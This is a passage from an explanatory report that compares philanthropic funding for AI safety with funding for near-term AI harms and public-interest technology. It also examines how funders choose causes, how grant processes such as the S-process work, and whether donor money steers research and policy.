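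Public-interest funders do this too. Packard's contribution to Humanity AI, for example, could appear once in Packard's records and again in the pooled fund's grants to groups such as TechEquity. Joint announcements can also lead to double counting. If the Rockefeller Foundation and the OpenAI Foundation each list the full $50 million for their partnership, the total will look like $100 million.

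The grants known to be counted more than once barely change the AI safety totals. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is harder to account for, because several AI companies, Schmidt Sciences, the Tactical Opportunities Fund and others paid into it, and nobody has published how much each gave.

### The three areas on one scale

The table below lists pledges, commitments and payments separately, and divides each pledge by the number of years it covers. Commitments are counted in full, however many years they cover, because few funders publish enough detail to divide them by year. The ten "other AI safety funders" are those in Manifund's table except Coefficient, the OpenAI Foundation and Beckers' fund. Their 2026 figure includes targets as well as grants, so it is less reliable than the rest.

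| Funder and area | Pledged, per year | Committed 2025 | Committed 2026 | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient, AI safety | none | $351m | $1,000m expected | no figure |
| Ten other AI safety funders | none | $157m | $592m, partly targets | no total |
| Jan Beckers' fund, AI safety | about $10m | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | none | $0 | $130m, unpublished | no figure |
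| Humanity AI, harms and oversight | $100m | no figure | $18m | no figure |
| McGovern, governance and rights | none | $10.5m | no figure | no figure |
| European AI & Society Fund, oversight | €2m | no figure | €1.1m | €2.4m in 2025 |
| OpenAI Foundation, jobs | none | $0 | $250m | no figure |
| NextLadder, AI tools | $67m | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| McGovern, AI tools and training | none | $52.9m | no figure | no figure |
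| OpenAI Foundation, health and communities | none | $41m | $285m | no figure |
| Current AI, mostly AI tools | no period given | $0 | $3.2m | no figure |

The last column is nearly empty. The only other payment figure is the OpenAI Foundation's "nearly $200 million" by late September 2026, which covers all its programmes. Tax forms will eventually fill some gaps, but nobody can yet say how much money has reached the people doing the work in any of the three areas.

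Some of the biggest pledges are missing from the table because they have no schedule. The largest is from Anthropic, which has promised 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The stake could be worth about $100 billion at a company valuation of $2 trillion, according to an AFP report in Asharq Al-Awsat, *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026). KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* describes nonprofits preparing to expand in the hope of receiving some of the money. If $100 billion were spread over 20 years, a period chosen here only for illustration, it would be $5 billion a year, more than the whole table's total. Without a published split between causes, the money could not be assigned to any one row.

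### Humanity AI and Coefficient

Humanity AI has pledged an average of $100 million a year, and Coefficient expects to commit $1 billion in 2026, so Coefficient looks ten times larger on these figures.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because Humanity AI's figure is an average over five years, while Coefficient's covers a single year of awards that will last more than a year. The ratio falls to between five and seven if we instead use the estimates of what Coefficient's recipients have available in 2026.

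Counting only grants with named recipients probably overstates how much more Coefficient gives than Humanity AI. For 2026, Coefficient's main AI fund and the three large awards missing from it come to about $480 million, roughly 27 times Humanity AI's $18 million in known grants. But the $18 million leaves out most members' own grants.

The last ratio could also change quickly. If Humanity AI awards the $10 million from its open call, the total it has awarded will rise by more than half. The first comparison would not change, because the $500 million already includes that money.

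The fairest estimate is probably between five and ten. Even that estimate counts all of Humanity AI's money as new, which its members haven't shown. Coefficient has published figures for three years in a row, so its growth is much easier to see.

### With AI tools and without them

Comparing whole areas requires one figure per funder per year. The totals below use commitments where funders publish them and average annual pledges where they don't. They include Humanity AI's full $100 million in both 2025 and 2026, which is generous, especially for 2025, when it existed for less than three months. The 2026 totals reuse the 2025 figures for McGovern and the European AI & Society Fund, on the assumption that both gave the same amount again.

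| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $508m | $1,732m |
| Near-term harms and oversight | $113m | $113m |
| The same, plus the OpenAI Foundation's jobs programme | $113m | $363m |
| The same, plus AI tools, training, health and community grants | $274m | $771m |

With AI tools and the jobs programme left out, AI safety received about four and a half times as much in 2025 and fifteen times as much in 2026. Counting the jobs programme lowers the 2026 ratio to just under five, and adding AI tools and the related grants lowers it to a little over two.

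The 2026 total for AI safety is the least reliable number in the table, because so much of it is a forecast. A more cautious total is $908 million, which spreads Coefficient's grants over three years, counts only half of the Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis targets, and leaves out the OpenAI Foundation's unpublished resilience grants. That is eight times the total for near-term harms and oversight, two and a half times that total if the jobs programme is included, and only about 1.2 times the widest total.

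The widest total could also rise to about $900 million, practically a tie with AI safety, if it included the Rockefeller and OpenAI partnership and a fifth of Current AI's $400 million, assuming that money lasts five years. But this comparison spreads Coefficient's long grants over several years while counting the OpenAI Foundation's health grants in full. Spreading the health grants over three years too would remove $150 million from the total and give AI safety a clear lead again.

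A wide definition of public-interest technology also changes what is being compared. The widest total includes money for Alzheimer's research data and a youth orchestra's rehearsal app. Both may be worth funding, but neither helps anyone check whether AI systems treat people fairly, so the narrower totals are more useful for measuring how much money goes to that work.

### Grants that fit two areas

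Some grants would be hard to classify even with perfect records. One example is Packard's support for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists from around the world to work on reducing AI's risks. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 in 2025 under "Special Initiatives" and $150,000 in 2026 under "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance". Packard halved its support between those years, but a search of the democracy heading alone would suggest that it began funding the dialogues in 2026.

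The dialogues' subject is closest to AI safety. But Packard belongs to Humanity AI, which has a democracy theme, so the 2026 grant might also count towards the $500 million. The coalition hasn't published a list that would show whether it does. If it does, the same $150,000 could appear in both AI safety and public-interest totals.

Coefficient, which funds AI safety, also has a call for proposals on health and wellbeing that could support work on near-term harms. It offers $10 million to $30 million in total, with individual grants from under $100,000 to $10 million, according to fundsforNGOs' *RFPs* (2026). Projects can include policy, research and practical services. The total is at most 3% of Coefficient's expected AI safety commitments for 2026, but if all of it went to work on near-term harms such as job loss, the $113 million total for that area would rise by 9% to 27%.

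The same is true of most disputed grants. Reclassifying $10 million from one area to the other hardly changes the total for AI safety but visibly changes the smaller total for near-term harms.

The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million jobs programme is the extreme case. The comparison counts it under near-term harms because job loss is a near-term harm. According to Manifund, however, the Foundation regards AI's economic effects as "part of the broader AI resilience agenda" and runs the work as a separate programme because of its scale. Counting the programme as resilience would nearly triple the resilience total and reduce the total for near-term harms and oversight from $363 million to $113 million.

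AI safety funders sometimes choose recipients that a public-interest foundation might also support. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave $1 million to HITRECORD, a platform for creative work, as one of eight grants totalling $7.08 million. Its online media programme now prioritises content about companies racing to replace workers and about worsening harms from advanced systems, as well as about loss of control. Schmidt Sciences is hard to classify for a different reason, since most of its AI portfolio supports useful applications or faster progress in AI, and only part belongs under safety.

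Humanity AI's open call will also be hard to divide. It accepts proposals for audits, and it may also fund AI products if people from the community they serve help design them. Nobody can tell how much of the $10 million will go to scrutiny and how much to tools until Humanity AI names the winners.

### Which conclusions hold under every method?

AI safety received more than near-term harms and oversight in both years by all of these methods. The gap is $545 million even in the cautious version for 2026, which counts the jobs programme as near-term harms and oversight. Closing it would require uncounted funding in that year alone to exceed Humanity AI's entire five-year pledge.

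The total for present-day harms and public-interest technology certainly leaves out some money, because Ford, Hewlett, Knight and others fund relevant work through wider technology or democracy programmes. The missing money is unlikely to come to half a billion dollars a year, since Ford's entire technology budget peaked at about $31 million a year in the early 2020s. The AI safety total has gaps too, since Coefficient's figure may leave out its policy grants.

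AI safety funding also grew rapidly between 2025 and 2026. Manifund's total more than triples, from $566 million to $1,852 million, but about a third of the increase comes from funders with a zero or no figure for 2025. Some of these, such as Lightcone Commons, were new, while others, such as Astralis, were already giving. If we apply Shekhtman and colleagues' check and count only funders with an amount for both years, the total rises about two and a half times, from $566 million to about $1,436 million. Other funders may miss their targets, but Coefficient committed as much in August 2026 as in the whole of 2025.

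Two common claims are less secure. The first is that AI safety receives more than all public-interest technology combined. In 2025 it received nearly twice as much, even with AI tools counted as public-interest technology, but whether it receives more in 2026 depends on forecasts and on how long the grants last. The second is that most public-interest money pays for tools and services. These make up 59% of the widest total in 2025 and 53% in 2026, but the 2026 share would fall below half without NextLadder, which will invest in companies as well as make grants.

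## Why do funders choose such different causes?

AI safety gets more money partly because its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, takes the unusual approach of comparing problems and picking those where it thinks a dollar will do the most good. Many foundations that fund work on near-term harms already have a mission, such as racial justice or democracy, and ask how AI affects it. How a funder finds and judges applicants narrows its choices further.

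### Three tests for a cause

Coefficient Giving's *Cause Selection*, a page from its years as Open Philanthropy, sets out three tests. A problem's importance depends on how many individuals it affects and how deeply. The problem is neglected if it gets little attention from others, especially other big philanthropists, and tractable if a funder has clear ways to help make significant progress.

Coefficient's staff keep a long list of possible causes. When one looks promising, they talk to a few experts and do background reading. If it still looks good, they interview many more experts, review the academic literature and sometimes make "learning grants" to find out what there is to fund. They then decide whether they could make enough good grants in the cause to justify hiring a specialist to lead that work. Coefficient may stay out of a cause if it can't find the right person.

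Coefficient picked its first causes this way in 2015 and 2016. Its chief executive, Berger, writes in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that a funder's choice of cause determines whom it hires and which organisations it considers. Early choices tend to last because a specialist in AI safety will mostly find more AI safety groups to fund.

Berger also says Coefficient now gives tractability less weight than the other two tests, because opportunities open and close unexpectedly and some causes that looked hopeless have made progress. This strengthens the case for work on catastrophic AI risk, where the stakes are enormous but nobody is sure which projects reduce the danger.

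### A small chance of a vast loss

Suppose a donor has $10 million and two options. The first is to fix hospital software that will otherwise cause 1,000 deaths. The second is to fund research that would cut the chance of AI killing all 8 billion people by one ten-thousandth, from 1% to 0.9999%. The expected number of lives saved by the research is 8 billion × 0.01 × 0.0001, or 8,000. That is eight times as many as the repair would save, even though the research has only a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the catastrophe.

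The answer depends on numbers that nobody can measure. If the research cuts the risk by one hundred-thousandth instead, it saves an expected 800 lives and the hospital is the better choice. Research can also backfire, for example by helping companies build powerful systems sooner. If it has a 45% chance of raising the risk by as much as it would otherwise lower it, the expected saving also drops to 800 lives. Open Philanthropy took this kind of gamble in 2017, when it funded OpenAI in the hope of influencing it.

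A funder's calculation should also change as a field grows, because the first few million dollars usually go to the best opportunities. AI safety had very few funders in 2015, but it now receives several times as much money as work on near-term harms and oversight. By budget alone, near-term harms are now the more neglected cause.

Coefficient Giving could reply that a budget means little unless you compare it with the size of the problem. Its *Our Funding Criteria* explains that its biomedical team often compares research funding with the amount of death and disability a disease causes. Berger's example is strep A, which kills nearly as many people as HIV/AIDS but gets about a hundredth as much money for vaccine research. But by that measure, a problem that might kill everyone looks neglected at almost any budget, so the test adds little to the judgment that the problem is important.

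Results are also slow to arrive, if they arrive at all. A charity that hands out malaria nets can learn from each distribution, but when a catastrophe doesn't happen, nobody can say whose grant prevented it. Berger thinks the enormous potential benefit can make up for this. Yet he also points out that Coefficient had funded protection against pandemics before COVID-19, and he still calls the world's response "deeply suboptimal".

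A funder that followed expected-value calculations like these literally would give all its money to one cause. For instance, if a year of an animal's suffering matters about as much as a year of human life, the funder should help only animals, because a dollar can prevent much more animal suffering than human suffering. Berger says Coefficient therefore doesn't use a single unit to compare its main groups of causes. It divides its budget according to how much weight it gives each moral outlook, and it expects to keep revising those weights. About a third of the money it directed in 2025 went to AI safety. Expected-value calculations help explain why Coefficient funds work on AI, but it sets AI's share of the budget by judgement rather than by formula.

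### Starting from rights and democracy

A foundation that bases its grants on rights can fund the hospital repair without comparing it with other causes. Patients have a right to safe and equal treatment, and an expected benefit to other people doesn't cancel it. The foundation needs evidence that somebody is being wronged and that a grant could help, but it doesn't need to estimate the probability of extinction or prove that it has found the world's worst problem.

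In its 2023 review, the European AI & Society Fund traced European foundations' focus on democracy to the experience of Nazism and the rebuilding of democracy after the war. The Dutch Democracy and Media Foundation, for example, supports independent journalism, and the Sigrid Rausing Trust in Britain has programmes on human rights and civic space. Either could fund work on automated surveillance of protesters without an AI programme, because that surveillance already threatens something it exists to protect.

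An advantage of this approach is that it relies on harms people can document, and the victims can say what they want done. It works much less well for dangers outside every foundation's mission. AI work also has to compete with each foundation's older work. Some of the groups the European fund supports are well established in health, migration or the environment and have fairly stable incomes. Even so, many of the fund's grantees said they would have to sharply cut or stop their AI work if nobody renewed the grant.

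### Champions and cautious boards

Whether a foundation notices the connection between AI and its mission often depends on one person. The European fund's interviewer found that foundations new to the subject usually had a "champion", either a trustee or a programme manager, who pushed for it. One manager had trained in computer science and kept pressing colleagues to think about how technology affected their fields. Another, a culture programme manager with a background in digital campaigning, got the leadership interested in digital art. That manager had to move slowly to stay within the programme's limits.

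Support from a senior figure isn't always enough to get a foundation to expand its AI funding. One trustee became interested in AI and directed money to two conferences, but the foundation was unlikely to go further because its staff lacked expertise and saw the field as "too complicated" and "too technical". At another foundation, a programme manager with no more expertise planned to hire outside contractors for the technical questions, so the difference seems to have been confidence as much as knowledge.

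The fund argues that foundations don't need computer scientists to judge what technology does to society, and that social scientists could do much of the work. That is true of a grant to study how an algorithm affects benefit claimants, but less so of a grant to test the algorithm. Some foundations also have trouble hiring, including Fondation de France, which struggled to find qualified staff even though its leadership had made digital change a priority.

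These are anonymous stories from a handful of foundations, so they can't show how common each obstacle is. But they help explain why foundations with similar missions can have very different AI budgets. At Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the donors themselves champion AI funding and have no sceptical board to persuade.

### Invitations and open calls

Coefficient finds most of its grants through its own research, according to Manifund. In an invitation-only process like this, staff look for a gap, find a group or founder who could fill it, and ask for a plan. They discuss the budget, check the people involved and write a recommendation for someone else to approve. This lets a funder create organisations that nobody had applied to start, and it saves unsuitable applicants a lot of work.

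Selection also favours people the funders' staff already know. The Astralis Foundation doesn't accept unsolicited requests outside its calls for proposals, and Macroscopic doesn't answer most of the proposals it receives. For many of the European fund's grantees, the main barrier was getting an introduction to a funder of this kind.

In an open call, the funder publishes a subject and a deadline, and anyone eligible can apply. The Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic designed the application for their joint call to take under an hour. They promised a first reply within four weeks and a decision within eight. Open calls give applicants the funder doesn't know a chance at a grant, though often a slim one. An open round run by grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund, funded 33 of 581 applications, or about 6%.

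An open call rarely changes a funder's choice of cause, because the funder picks the subject before anyone applies. Coefficient's Project Tailwind, launched in September 2026, invites founders to propose new AI safety organisations and offers from $200,000 to more than $200 million. It automatically screens out ideas unrelated to catastrophic AI risk, so someone with an excellent plan to fight discrimination in hiring software would need another funder.

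### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund shares the decision among several evaluators, whom it calls Recommenders. According to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*, each round has between four and twelve of them. The "S" stands for simulation. A round takes six to eight months and works roughly like this:

1. Applicants fill in a form that also requests an early "Speculation Grant". Anyone who gets one is guaranteed a place in the round.
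2. For each applicant, every evaluator states how much they value the first dollar and each further dollar. Economists call this a marginal utility function. It usually slopes downwards, because an organisation's first $100,000 tends to matter more than its tenth.
3. The evaluators discuss the applicants and revise their numbers.
4. The funder states, in much the same way, how much they value giving each evaluator more money to direct.
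5. Software simulates the spending. The evaluators take turns, and each gives money to the applicant whose next dollar they value most.
6. The funder makes any final changes and decides what to pay.

A simplified example shows how this differs from a vote. Two evaluators each have $100,000, and each scores how much the first $100,000 would be worth at each of three organisations.

| | Research lab | Think tank | Trade union |
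|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Evaluator B | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Average | 6 | 5.5 | 4 |

If the funder averaged the evaluators' ratings, the lab and the think tank would get the money. In the S-process, evaluator A funds the lab and evaluator B funds the union, even though A thinks the union's project is worthless. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* describes this as deliberate, since the process favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over those that everyone finds acceptable.

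In its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $170,000 for Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell University. All of it came from evaluators on one of the fund's three tracks, the Fairness Track. The fund is mainly concerned with human extinction, but it had appointed people who valued this work, so it supported a lab that a public-interest foundation might also have chosen. The Fairness evaluators directed only $1.8 million, about 5% of the round.

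The fund also simulates an extra evaluator whose scores are the average of everyone else's. This helps organisations with broad but moderate support. FAR.AI got $676,000 of its $919,000 through the simulated evaluator, which accounted for only about a tenth of the round's money.

### What went wrong in 2026

If a grant needs only one enthusiastic evaluator, the process can fund something the other evaluators consider harmful. Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the process, says it is responsible for the effects of grants it helps arrange and can refuse to arrange them. In 2026 it asked nine outside organisations for their opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants.

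Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) acknowledges that the company first told evaluators that the panel would vote and could approve or veto grants, when it was only meant to advise. The company's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, took responsibility. In an update that Manifund quotes, he said the round's process had caused confusion, delays and "backlash from some Evaluators". The company also declined to arrange some grants that evaluators had recommended.

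The company said, reasonably, that it did not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to support work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. But the evaluators' frustration is also understandable. They had spent a good deal of time on their recommendations, and the funders have the final say, according to the fund's description of the process.

Three of the panel's four named members, the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation, were themselves recommended for money in the 2025 round. Organisations in the same field know the projects well but may compete with them for grants. The company shows individual opinions only to its staff and the funders, so evaluators can't check whether a negative opinion came from a rival.

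The evaluators also had too much to read. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a job with more than 200 applications that was supposed to take 30 hours, or about nine minutes per application before any discussion. Mowshowitz, who had taken part three times before, spent more than 30 hours and still felt short of time. Evaluators were also asked to return to every application several times, which made the problem worse. Mowshowitz nevertheless thought the applicants were much better than in earlier years and remained positive about the process overall.

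Lightcone Commons, which uses a version of the same method, lets evaluators ignore applications outside their subjects. This saves time, but an unusual project may fall outside every evaluator's subject. Lightcone Commons also pays evaluators 2% of the money donors let them direct, so someone trusted with $5 million would earn $100,000. The fee should attract good people, though it also gives them a reason to please donors.

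### Are there too few grantmakers?

All these methods need people to judge applicants. In May 2026, Muehlhauser argued that a shortage of staff to investigate grants was holding up AI safety funding. He based this partly on Coefficient's trouble with hiring. Coefficient often hired fewer people than planned, and when a strong candidate turned down a job, there was often nobody to take their place. It also wanted to start dozens of organisations, such as one to publish safety scorecards for AI companies, and had closed one of its open calls to make time for this.

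A former Coefficient grantmaker roughly estimated in March 2026 that only 30 to 60 people worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants. If they handled all of the $1.85 billion that Manifund forecasts for the year, each would be responsible for $31 million to $62 million on average.

Sceptics asked why Coefficient didn't hire more of the many young people who want such jobs. Muehlhauser replied that it did hire some straight from university, but these hires needed experienced managers, who were also scarce. Another commenter pointed out that the people he gave as examples had all studied at Harvard or Oxford. Coefficient's high standards probably account for part of the shortage, but they are easy to defend when each new employee directs so much money.

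When EA Funds launched its new fund in August, it gave a different explanation, that the field had too few organisations to use the money that was coming. The two explanations are fairly compatible, since Muehlhauser wanted more grantmakers largely so that they could create organisations.

By September, Coefficient Giving had reduced the number of required approvals, shortened its investigations and dropped some steps for grants that were clearly good enough. It worked on speeding up in the spring and may have started before Muehlhauser's post, so the changes weren't necessarily a response to it. Fewer checks make it easier for a bad grant to get funded, but they also leave the decision with the staff who know the applicant best.

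Larger grants also save time, because one grant of $50 million takes much less work than fifty of $1 million. Most of the grants above $20 million that Coefficient has ever made for catastrophic risks date from 2026. Making larger grants suits established groups that can quickly absorb the money, but it does little for a newcomer who needs $50,000.

In September, Coefficient still said that staff time was its main limit and that it was "hiring aggressively". By 15 October its careers page listed no open roles, according to Manifund, and would-be grantmakers could only leave a general expression of interest. Coefficient may have filled its vacancies or been between hiring rounds.

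## Does philanthropic money steer AI research and policy?

Donors have helped build AI safety as a field and have paid for AI specialists to work in government offices. It is much less clear whether their money changes what researchers study or what lawmakers decide. The main studies look at communities, co-authors and citations, and none shows what the same people would have done without the grants.

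Critics have long charged that a few donors set the agenda. A month after FTX collapsed, Gebru (2022) argued in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* that the movement was driving AI's research agenda. Pirate Wires, an online magazine, expects the new AI millionaires to give through a small group of organisations such as Coefficient and Longview. AI safety funding is already concentrated, with Coefficient alone making more than half of the commitments. But this doesn't prove that donors set the agenda, because a dominant donor can still pay mostly for work that people already wanted to do.

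### An ethnography of AI safety

*Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, is an ethnographic study, which looks closely at how members of the AI safety community talk and work. An "epistemic culture" is a group's shared ways of producing knowledge. According to CITP, the technology policy centre at Princeton where the researchers worked, the paper examines four activities that hold the community together: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions.

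Forums and career advice bring in students and help them find jobs, often at AI companies, where they keep reading research by other members. Prizes also reach outsiders. The donor chooses the question, and everyone who enters works on it, although only the winners get paid. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that members now work in so many companies, universities and policy organisations that they will keep a voice in debates about AI.

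Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the study began in 2022, when Bankman-Fried's money looked likely to boost an already tight-knit community. Some computer science professors used FTX grants to buy themselves out of a semester's teaching. They saw the money as "just a grant that I got from somewhere", she said, and didn't look into the ideas behind it.

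The professors are the study's most direct evidence of steering, because they spent a semester on the donor's subject instead of teaching, though some may have applied because they already wanted to work on it. Ahmed had also been meeting members of the community since she was a graduate student at Berkeley, and the community kept growing after FTX went bankrupt. FTX's money therefore can't be the main reason the community exists, though other donors kept funding it.

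An ethnography can show how influence might work, but not how many people it affected. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to examine the AI ethics community in depth, so their study can't show whether AI safety donors steer researchers more than other donors do. Ford, Hewlett and New America built a field too, through their university network. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites the ethnography and says the culture it describes "drives much of today's research", a stronger claim than an ethnography can support.

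Ahmed's complaint about disclosure is easier to act on. She told Hendrix that she and her colleagues had seen forum posts advising people not to mention a project's links to effective altruism. Researchers in other fields often have to disclose who paid for their work, and grant recipients in AI safety could do the same with little effort.

There is better evidence that some donors want to steer research. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, draw on 46 interviews with people in effective altruism, the study of existential risk and transhumanism, plus 15 more about AI safety. They argue that effective altruists aim to "reshape whole fields of expertise", as some earlier philanthropists did. In one of their examples, an effective altruist with no background in medicine grouped malaria, tuberculosis and HIV/AIDS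 with "neglected tropical diseases", because malaria also seemed underfunded for the harm it does. Specialists use that term for illnesses that get less attention than those three. The example does not show whether the specialists changed their research as a result.

### Two groups that seldom write together

If donors had divided researchers into camps, researchers should mostly write papers with others in their own camp. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked for this pattern in 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched the papers for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to discard those that weren't about either subject. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

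They labelled a paper "pure safety" or "pure ethics" if it matched terms from only one list, and "mixed" if it matched both. To study collaboration, they kept the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and linked any two who had written a paper together.

| | Safety only | Ethics only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 (45%) | 2,959 (46%) | 609 (9%) |
| Authors with two or more papers | 1,233 (27%) | 1,003 (22%) | 2,328 (51%) |

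In the study, 83% of collaborations stay within one camp. The figure would be about 50% if authors had picked partners at random, so the separation is real. But the study's percentages for safety, for ethics and for both together are consistent with each other only if links to mixed authors are left out. The 83% therefore applies only to the half of authors who stick to one subject. The other half have published on both subjects or used both sets of terms.

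Roytburg and Miller's evidence that contact between the safety and ethics camps depends on a few people is also weaker than it looks. They report that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the camps, but the figure was still 53% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. Most of the concentration probably comes from a few prolific authors who connect everybody, whatever their subject. The better evidence of a divide is that only 16.9% of safety and ethics authors can reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random.

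The study doesn't test whether funding caused any of this. It lists separate "funding streams", conferences and university departments as things that sustain the divide, but it collected no data on grants. Its safety terms also cover ordinary reliability problems, such as keeping a system accurate when conditions change, so many of the "safety" papers may have nothing to do with catastrophic risk or the donors who fund work on it.

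### Does safety money crowd out work on present harms?

Critics often say that worry about future catastrophe takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. Roytburg and Miller call this the "distraction argument". It needs separate evidence for each of the three resources.

The case that AI safety crowds out work on present-day AI harms is weakest for money, because the two areas have mostly different donors. If Moskovitz and Tuna stopped funding AI safety, they would probably give more to their other causes, such as global health and farm animal welfare, rather than to audits of hiring software. The MacArthur programme manager who described the decline in US grants against algorithmic bias didn't blame AI safety for it.

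Competition for talent is a more plausible worry, since a student who joins a lab to study loss of control can't spend the same years testing welfare algorithms. But the conference papers don't show ethics research disappearing, as ethics-only papers slightly outnumbered safety-only papers between 2020 and 2025. This comparison probably undercounts safety research, because it leaves out preprints, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes researchers worried about existential risk building their own intellectual ecosystem outside universities. The comparison also ends before the huge grants of 2026, which could attract many more people.

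The evidence on whether philanthropic money steers lawmakers' attention is mostly critics' judgement. Ahmed told Hendrix that lawmakers who listen to speculative warnings have less time for problems whose solutions they could test. In the same discussion, Jacob Metcalf of Data & Society said that nonprofits linked to effective altruism spent $10 million a year on congressional fellowships, and asked, "How much oxygen is that taking up?" Nobody in the discussion offered a way to measure this, such as counting hearings or bills on each subject before and after the fellows arrived.

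### How company money compares

AI safety and ethics together made up only about 6% of the conference papers that Roytburg and Miller collected. Companies and governments have far more influence over the rest of AI research than philanthropists do.

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, used acknowledgements to trace the funders of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. Companies funded 0.6% of papers in 1998, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. On average from 2018 to 2022, companies funded 10% of papers, public bodies and nonprofits funded 51%, and the rest named no funder. The study doesn't separate foundations from governments, so it gives no figure for philanthropy.

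Company-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or nonprofit funding and 10 for those with no listed funder. But companies may choose researchers who would have written influential papers anyway. The study also overstates the connection when it says that the type of funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation in citations. The correlation was 0.133, and the share of variation is the square of that, or less than 2%.

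The evidence that company money narrows research is also modest. Company-funded papers cite one another somewhat more than other papers cite them, which Gnewuch and Ruas call insularity, but this pattern is even stronger among papers with public or nonprofit funding and among the remaining papers. The ten most-cited fields received 77% of the citations in company-funded papers, 75% in papers with public or nonprofit funding and 72% in the rest. These differences could reflect what companies choose to fund. A study would have to follow the same researchers before and after their grants to show that the money changed their interests.

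Acknowledgements also leave out much of what companies provide, including computing, data and jobs. Gnewuch and Ruas cite earlier research finding that 59% of papers in leading journals on AI's ethical and social effects had at least one author with financial ties to big technology companies. The AI Now Institute argues that company labs shape the field by dominating conferences, and that building ever larger models takes resources only these companies control. A university researcher who depends on a company's models may avoid questions the company dislikes, even if a foundation pays the researcher's salary.

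### The fellows in Washington

*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarises an October 2023 Politico report that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation each had one of these fellows, as did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Critics told Politico they feared the network's focus on long-term risks would distract Congress from rules that would restrain technology companies sooner.

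The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays the salaries of fellows who work in government, which a 1970 law allows nonprofits to do. Open Philanthropy helped to start Horizon and gave almost $3 million for its first class of fellows. Horizon's founder, Remco Zwetsloot, answered criticism of the fellowship in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said that Horizon takes no policy positions, lets fellows and their host offices decide what to work on, and refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes. One fellow had helped to run a federal programme of free COVID tests and masks, and others worked on subjects such as auditing AI tools for equity.

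Even with a rule against donors giving instructions, influence can come from how fellows are selected. Horizon picks the fellows and trains them for about ten weeks before they meet potential hosts. If most applicants already worry about catastrophic risk, the fellows may raise that concern without being told to.

Two years later the criticism came from the right as well. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign buyers for advanced chips. His office didn't say whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Many national security conservatives want to restrict chip sales to China anyway, so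 the timing is little evidence that the fellow influenced it. Some fellows have also published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against heavy regulation, which suggests the fellows don't all share one position.

The two sets of critics disagree about whom the fellows serve. Politico's sources thought they might help technology companies escape regulation, and Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight told the Washington Examiner that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". But the paper's examples are about limits on chip exports, which would cost chipmakers such as Nvidia money. Some fellows may serve the companies' interests while others work against them. The work each fellow drafted would be a more useful guide than the source of their funding.

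Stretton's objection, that fellows shouldn't work on policies that interest their funders, would also apply to other programmes. Ford, Hewlett and Packard all fund TechCongress and have views about technology policy. Horizon differs mostly in that it depended heavily on one fortune. Good Ventures gave it $11.8 million in 2023. For comparison, Lazzaro reports that five big technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022.

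### Who speaks for civil society?

In Europe, the argument has been about who counts as civil society. In its 2023 review, the European AI & Society Fund objected to a well-publicised open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute. The institute attended many of the same policy forums as the fund's grantees, and the fund warned that many policymakers would mistake the institute's position for the "civil society view". It said most of the letter's signatories already had a voice through industry or influential universities, whereas its grantees spoke for fundamental rights, social justice and the people AI affects.

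This was a prediction, and the fund named no official who had made the mistake. It described the institute as largely funded by Elon Musk's foundation, which seems out of date, since a cryptocurrency gift the institute received in 2021 was more than 60 times as large as Musk's. The fund's grantees also compete with the institute for officials' attention. Still, the concern is reasonable, because a ministry that invites one nonprofit to speak for the public will hear something quite different from the Future of Life Institute than from a group that represents Amazon workers or migrants. The ministry could ask each group who funds it and whom it represents.

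### Sacks, Berger and the newer critics

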